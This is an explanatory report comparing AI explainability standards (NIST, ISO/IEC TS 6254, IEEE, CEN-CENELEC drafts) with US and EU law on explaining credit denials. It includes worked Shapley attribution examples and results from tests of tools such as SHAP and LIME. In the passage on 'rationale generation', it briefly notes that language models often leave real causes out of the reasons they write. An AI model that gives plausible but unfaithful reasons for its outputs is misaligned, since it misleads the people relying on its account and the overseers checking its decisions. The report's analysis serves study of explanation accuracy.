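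There are good reasons to allow justifications. If an AI system proves a theorem, a mathematician needs a valid proof and may not care how the system found it. A doctor who tells a patient about a serious illness needs evidence that establishes the diagnosis. ISO/IEC note that people who use AI often want to be able to justify their actions to others, and a justification can serve that purpose. These readers want to check whether the output is right, which is a question of decision accuracy.

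But ISO/IEC also list "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the objectives of explainability, along with finding the causes of incorrect decisions. Only a rationale can meet either objective, because a justification could make a decision look sound when the system had based it on race.

The definition would be safer if every explanation had to make clear whether it is a rationale or a justification. The lender could then write, "Your income is below our minimum, although the model did not use it," and nobody would mistake the income minimum for the model's reason.

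ISO's definition of an explanation also merges two of NIST's principles. Under NIST's principles, a letter that nobody can understand is still an explanation, though not a meaningful one, but it doesn't meet ISO's definition. That definition refers only to "humans" in general, so a letter that a statistician can follow might qualify even if the applicant can't. ISO's definition of explainability is closer to NIST's wording about intended consumers, because it requires that "a given human audience" can comprehend the reasons.

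The definition is less clear about invented causes. If a rationale is by definition what a decision was based on, a letter with an invented cause doesn't express a rationale, so it is not an explanation unless it happens to contain a justification. A lender would then have to test a letter's accuracy before it could know whether it had given an explanation. NIST's approach of calling the letter an explanation and then judging it inaccurate is easier to work with.

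### Behavioural accuracy and simulatability

ISO/IEC define 30 terms, but not explanation accuracy or faithfulness. The closest term is behavioural accuracy, the "adequacy between the outcomes to which the explanation leads and the actual decisions" of the system. Surrogate fidelity and AXE are based on the same idea.

An explanation can have perfect behavioural accuracy but poor explanation accuracy in NIST's sense. For example, an explanation that cites the debt collector's note predicts the lender's past decisions as well as one that cites the delinquency. For a single refusal, even the letter about low income is behaviourally accurate, because a reader would expect a refusal from it and the system did refuse.

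A true explanation can also do badly if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it, and the definition doesn't specify whether a person or a program draws the conclusion. A program can apply a surrogate's rules exactly, while a person may misapply them, so the two could give different results. The definition also doesn't specify whether the "actual decisions" include answers to test queries or only decisions about real applicants. Behavioural accuracy can distinguish the note from the delinquency only if answers to test queries count.

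ISO defines simulatability as people's ability to get the output by mentally applying the criteria in the information they receive. NIST's Meaningful principle is broader because it requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation, and predicting the output is only one way to test that understanding. ISO's definition excludes language models used in place of human readers.

High simulatability doesn't make an explanation true either, as the short rules that misled the law students showed. ISO has one term for whether an explanation predicts decisions and another for whether people can work out the output, but none for how well the stated causes match the real ones, which NIST's accuracy principle is mainly about.

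### Comprehension ahead of faithfulness

The specification does use the word "faithfulness", without defining it, in a passage on what different readers need. ISO/IEC note that developers can use explanations of a system's inner workings, which end users may find incomprehensible. In their example, a loan applicant gains more from an explanation that covers things they can understand and control. Several inputs often influence an output, so the explanation can cover only those the applicant can control, favouring "comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system".

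On a generous reading, this is advice about which true reasons to mention. It would allow a letter that stresses high utilization, which the applicant can reduce by paying off debt, and omits the delinquency, which they can't undo. Such a letter is incomplete but true, like NIST's tornado warning. The letter about low income would still not be allowed, because income had no influence on the model.

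Even so, the letter could mislead the applicant about what will help. Lowering utilization would reduce the score from 9.5 to 5.5, and the application would still be refused. The applicant would also have to wait until the recent inquiries no longer counted, which would bring the score down to 3. A letter that emphasises what people can control should also tell them whether changing it would be enough.

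The ISO passage sets no limit on how much faithfulness an explanation may give up. NIST's "flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" had the same weakness. ISO uses the word "can", so strictly the passage only describes a possibility, but a lender could still quote it to defend a letter that is easy to read but wrong.

ISO/IEC may set such a limit in Annex C, "Concerns and limitations", which the opening clauses mention. The free preview stops before the annex, but the annex's headings appear in a draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025. They include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. Most of these are mistakes readers can make with an explanation. "Excessive persuasion" is the closest to the danger of plausible but false reasons. The published annex is "informative", meaning it contains no requirements.

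Clause 7.4.2, on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, is also available only to buyers. It is short, starting on page 11 and ending by page 13. A lender would have to buy the standard to learn whether the clause contains a test of accuracy in NIST's sense.

The table of contents lists a method called "rationale generation as auxiliary output", which seems to mean that a system writes its reasons alongside its answer. Under ISO's definition, such text expresses a rationale only if it identifies causes that affected the decision. Language models often leave such causes out of the reasons they write, so a tester would have to check whether the text expresses a rationale, as the method's name implies.

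BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), the UK standards body's announcement of the specification, describes it as a framework for ensuring that organisations can explain decisions "clearly and meaningfully" to those affected. A guidance document can't ensure that explanations are meaningful, and the announcement doesn't claim that they will be accurate. The letter's justification about low income would be clear even if it were inaccurate.

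### European standards under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the Act, including a draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency, and doesn't mention explanations.

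In March 2026, the draft covered both transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. By July the two topics were in separate documents, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, showed both as under development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, has since listed a September 2026 draft on human oversight.

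CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the expected date for the first harmonised standards. The Commission will then assess whether they can be listed in the Official Journal. A lender therefore had no finished harmonised standard on transparency to follow in mid-2026.

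CEN-CENELEC's related draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026, uses firmer wording. Under it, a system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should let an authority reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. This overlaps with the process half of NIST's accuracy principle and with its knowledge limits principle. The draft lists monitoring and spotting risks as the purposes of logging, but not explaining decisions. Still, if a lender's logs preserved each application and the version of the model that scored it, an examiner could rerun a refusal and test the reasons given in the letter.

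CEN-CENELEC has completed one European standard on transparency, *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). It sets out the kinds of information an organisation might disclose about an AI system, including its intended purposes, functional limitations and the features its model uses. Its table of contents has no clause on testing explanations.

Such disclosures could still expose some false explanations. If the lender publishes an honest list of the model's features, anyone can see that income is not on it, so a letter that cites income must be false. The list would not expose a letter that names recent inquiries as the main reason when the delinquency counted for more.

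Luxembourg's list classes TS 6254 as an international document, not a European one. Nothing in the list suggests that the AI Act's standards will adopt ISO's definition of an explanation. Even a strict transparency standard might do little for loan applicants, because the transparency requirement concerns information for the organisation that uses the system, which in lending is the bank.

### The four principles in each document

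The entries for the IEEE, ISO and European documents rest on public summaries and free previews, so the full texts may contain more.

| Document | Cites NIST's 2021 report? | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy | Knowledge limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Playbook (2023, under revision) | Yes | Organisations explain the model and interpret its output | Fit descriptions to the user; test them with users | Playbook suggests testing fidelity, with no set measure or passing score | Document them; fail safely beyond them |
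| IEEE 2894 (guide, 2024) | Not in the summary | Types of method and where each applies | Part of the stated aim | "Performance evaluation", not specified further | Not in the summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (technical specification, 2025) | Not in the preview | A rationale or a justification | Part of the definition of an explanation; also simulatability | A rationale must identify real causes, but a justification need not; behavioural accuracy covers only decisions | No defined term |
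| IEEE P2976 (draft standard) | Not in the scope | Requirements for partial and strong explainability | Not in the scope | Not in the scope | Not in the scope |
| EN ISO/IEC 12792 (European standard, 2025) | Not in the preview | Information about the system, not reasons for single decisions | Information relevant to each kind of reader | No clause on testing explanations | Disclose functional limitations and precluded uses |
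| prEN 18229-2 (draft European standard) | Not in the scope | Requirements for transparency, with no mention of explanations | Not in the scope | Not in the scope | Not in the scope |

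## Credit denials, where the law requires accurate reasons

Unlike these standards, US law requires a lender to give true reasons for refusing credit. The lender must either state the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

The duty to explain a denial dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct errors in their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which implements the Act. A refusal is legally an "adverse action", and the letter telling the applicant about it is an adverse action notice.

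### What counts as a reason

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. It must name any factor that was a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

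These rules settle several cases that ISO's definition of an explanation leaves open. The letter that cites low income violates them because the loan model never scored income. If the lender automatically denies everyone with a delinquency at the first step, it must name the delinquency and can't cite the applicant's other three factors instead. The lender also can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant has no control over it.

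This requirement matches the stricter form of NIST's accuracy principle, because the reasons must be specific to the refusal and a general account of the model is not enough. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rules set no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A notice therefore lists selected features, and the interpretation doesn't define which reasons count as "principal".

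It does give two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and name the largest shortfalls. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. In the small loan model, however, short history and high utilization add 4 points together, and neither has a score of its own. A lender with such a model has no obvious accepted result to compare its own with.

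### Changes since 2022

The CFPB confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It also reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that only approximate a model, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The agency didn't specify how lenders should do this. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for notices.

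The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal removed an explicit reminder to check explanation software, but the circulars had only explained the duty. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation did not change.

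The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), followed in April 2026. It ended liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms one group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and it left the notice requirement in place. Accurate reasons may now matter more. Previously, a neutral policy with unequal effects could violate the Act if the lender had no business justification for it or could reasonably have used a less discriminatory alternative. Now that this is no longer a violation, a claim of discrimination depends more on why the lender refused people.

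### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, the Wells Fargo researchers who proposed Shapley values for credit denials, compare the refused applicant with an approved one. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure, which works as follows:

1. The lender chooses an approved reference profile.
2. It subtracts the reference's log-odds of default from the applicant's.
3. It puts closely correlated inputs, such as several measures of late payment, into one group.
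4. It divides the difference among the groups by Shapley values.
5. It names the groups with the largest shares.

With two factors, the share of the first is

E₁ = ½ { [f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + [f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)] }

where f is the log-odds, d₁ and d₂ are the denied applicant's values, and a₁ and a₂ are the reference's. For short history and high utilization in the loan model, the first bracket is 4 and the second is 0, so short history gets 2. With K factors the lender has to run the model on 2ᴷ combinations. That is 16 for the loan model and about a million for 20 factors, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

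They tried the procedure on simulated credit-card data with ten inputs. Their model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the estimated risk. They argue that all credit models should have such constraints, because otherwise the true reasons for a refusal may make no sense. The constraint did not worsen predictions here. On new data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for an unconstrained one.

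One refused applicant had an estimated 85.8% chance of default. Without grouping, the two largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the total amount overdue (1.71), so a two-reason notice would have listed late payment twice. With the inputs in five groups, late payments got 4.48 and the age of the applicant's credit history got 1.79. A notice based on these groups would be more informative because it would give two different reasons.

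Grouping also avoids testing the model on people who couldn't exist, such as someone with four overdue accounts who owes nothing on them. But it can make the reason vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large share for a group of credit-card inputs doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

### Two reasons for the loan applicant

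For the applicant with all four adverse factors, the procedure gives attribution A, so a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. Shanklin and colleagues object that if the utilization figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

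That objection is fair for an applicant who can correct only one thing, but weaker for one who can correct everything in the letter. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers the score from 9.5 to 4, and the lender approves anyone below 5. A letter based on attribution B would list history and utilization, and correcting both would lower the score only to 5.5, so the applicant would still be refused. Correcting delinquency and either history or utilization would help most, lowering the score by 7, but neither attribution ranks such a pair as its top two.

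If either short history or high utilization were enough to add the 4 points, removing one factor at a time would attribute them to neither. If that penalty were 6 points and the applicant had no other adverse factors, the lender would refuse the applicant and this method would find no reason. A lender can't send a notice without reasons, so this method can't be the general rule.

Shapley values do assign part of the 4-point penalty to each factor in this case, but the split is 2 points each, the same as in attribution A. An applicant who pays down debt would gain 4 points in the original model and nothing in the altered one, yet the Shapley values are identical for both models.

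The lender could avoid the problem for this applicant by naming all four factors, since the CFPB's guideline allows for four. But when a model has hundreds of inputs and many of them count against the applicant, the lender has to choose which ones to name.

### What the setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to show how a legal setting can justify some choices in a test of accuracy and leave others open. They conclude that the reference should be an approved profile near the approval line, because a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and one of the CFPB's examples uses people who only just passed. Applicants who want to qualify next time also need to know how they fell short of the standard, and comparing them with an excellent borrower doesn't show that.

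Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but don't use one in their example. Their reference had a 1.6% chance of default, while the approval line was at 25%. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance, which is 3.24 points of log-odds above the reference but only 0.22 above the line. So about 93% of the difference that the procedure explained was the gap between the reference and the line, which an applicant exactly on the line would also have had.

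A reference near the line is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't identify a single profile. In the loan model, five approved profiles differ from the refused applicant in just two factors. The notice depends on which one the lender picks:

| Reference | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries | Two reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factors | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
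| Short history and high utilization only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history and delinquency only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | Utilization, inquiries |
| Average over all five near profiles | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Delinquency, then a tie between history and utilization |

Each row correctly divides the difference between the applicant and its reference. The second row has the profile closest to the line, at 4 points, which is a reason to use it. But a lender could pick whichever nearby profile produces the most convenient letter, so it should set the rule for choosing references before it sees any applications.

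The regulation doesn't prescribe how to treat joint effects. Dividing them among the factors avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors and improve their chances, the effect of correcting a factor matters more. The regulation supports both purposes, so Shanklin and colleagues ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should determine which factors the letter mentions. A lender could also avoid the choice by naming short history and high utilization as one joint reason.

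### Testing the tools that lenders use

The study by Blattner and colleagues, for the non-profit FinRegLab, tested explanation tools on realistic credit models. The researchers used a major US credit bureau's records on more than 600,000 people, about half to train models that predict credit-card default and the rest to test them. Two of the models were simple, including a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The two complex ones, a neural network and a large set of decision trees, used 652 inputs each. The researchers then took 3,000 people whose predicted chance of default was more than 10% according to the decision trees, and treated them as if they had been refused credit.

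For each refusal, five companies' tools and four open-source versions each named four inputs as the reasons. Nobody knew the correct reasons, so the researchers used two tests that need no reference labels. The first finds the person most similar to the applicant on the four named inputs and checks whether the model would approve that person. If it would, an input the tool didn't name must have affected the decision. The second improves the four inputs where possible and measures how far the predicted risk falls. As a control, the researchers ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random.

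| | Complex models: similar person approved | Complex models: refusal reversed | Logistic regression: similar person approved | Logistic regression: refusal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower figures are better in the "similar person approved" columns, and higher figures are better in the "refusal reversed" columns. For the complex models, SHAP was easily the best on both tests, and LIME was hardly better than chance. For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the similar-person test and LIME did better on the reversal test.

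The tests address different parts of the legal duty. If similar people were approved, that suggests the notice left out a principal reason. If improving the named inputs lowers the risk, that shows the model scored them. The researchers also checked whether improving the named inputs lowered the risk more than improving their closest correlates, which helps to separate a delinquency from something that usually accompanies it. On the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table passed this check every time and LIME passed it 56% of the time.

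Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored their sign. With one of them, the model would have approved 24% of the similar people. A large negative value means the input counted in the applicant's favour, so these tools can list a strength as a reason for refusal. A lender can prevent this by sorting on positive values.

Even good tools gave different reasons for the same refusal. On the complex models, two SHAP tools of the better kind shared only 1.8 of their four inputs on average, although they used the same basic method to explain the same model. Sorting the inputs into 14 broad kinds, such as "loan balance" or "credit utilization", raised the average overlap to 2.25 kinds. Some of the disagreement was therefore between near-duplicate inputs, but much of it remained after sorting.

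The researchers also asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per person, which would have got 80% of people approved. For the neural network, they suggested 137 changes, which would have got only 27% approved. For the decision trees, one company's suggestions would have got 98% of applicants approved, but they involved 235 changes per person, and more than a quarter of those were larger or smaller than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. On the complex models, the typical route to approval shared only one input with the four reasons for refusal, and for more than a third of applicants it shared none. So a letter that accurately explains a refusal may be a poor guide to getting approved, which illustrates the difference between attributions A and B.

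These results compare tools with one another and with chance, so they can't show that any tool found the true principal reasons. The study also didn't examine the letters sent to applicants. Lenders translate inputs into standard phrases for these letters, and a phrase can be misleading even when the list of inputs is accurate. Some of the refused people were so far above the 10% line that no four changes could be expected to help.

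### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data.

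The words "actually applied" have much the same effect as "actually considered or scored" in the US. They rule out the letter about low income, so this right requires accuracy in NIST's sense. It also requires meaningfulness, because the court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is closer to attribution B, which predicts the effect of a change, than to a division of responsibility. But the court didn't prescribe a test, and it left trade secrets for a regulator or court to weigh case by case.

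Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers credit scoring of individuals, including cases where a loan officer makes the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements are in a different chapter, but a delay could still affect Article 86 because it covers only high-risk systems.

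Article 86 is closer to NIST's Meaningful principle than to its accuracy principle. Unlike Regulation B's official interpretation, the article doesn't expressly require accuracy, though a court could well decide that a false account doesn't explain the system's role at all.
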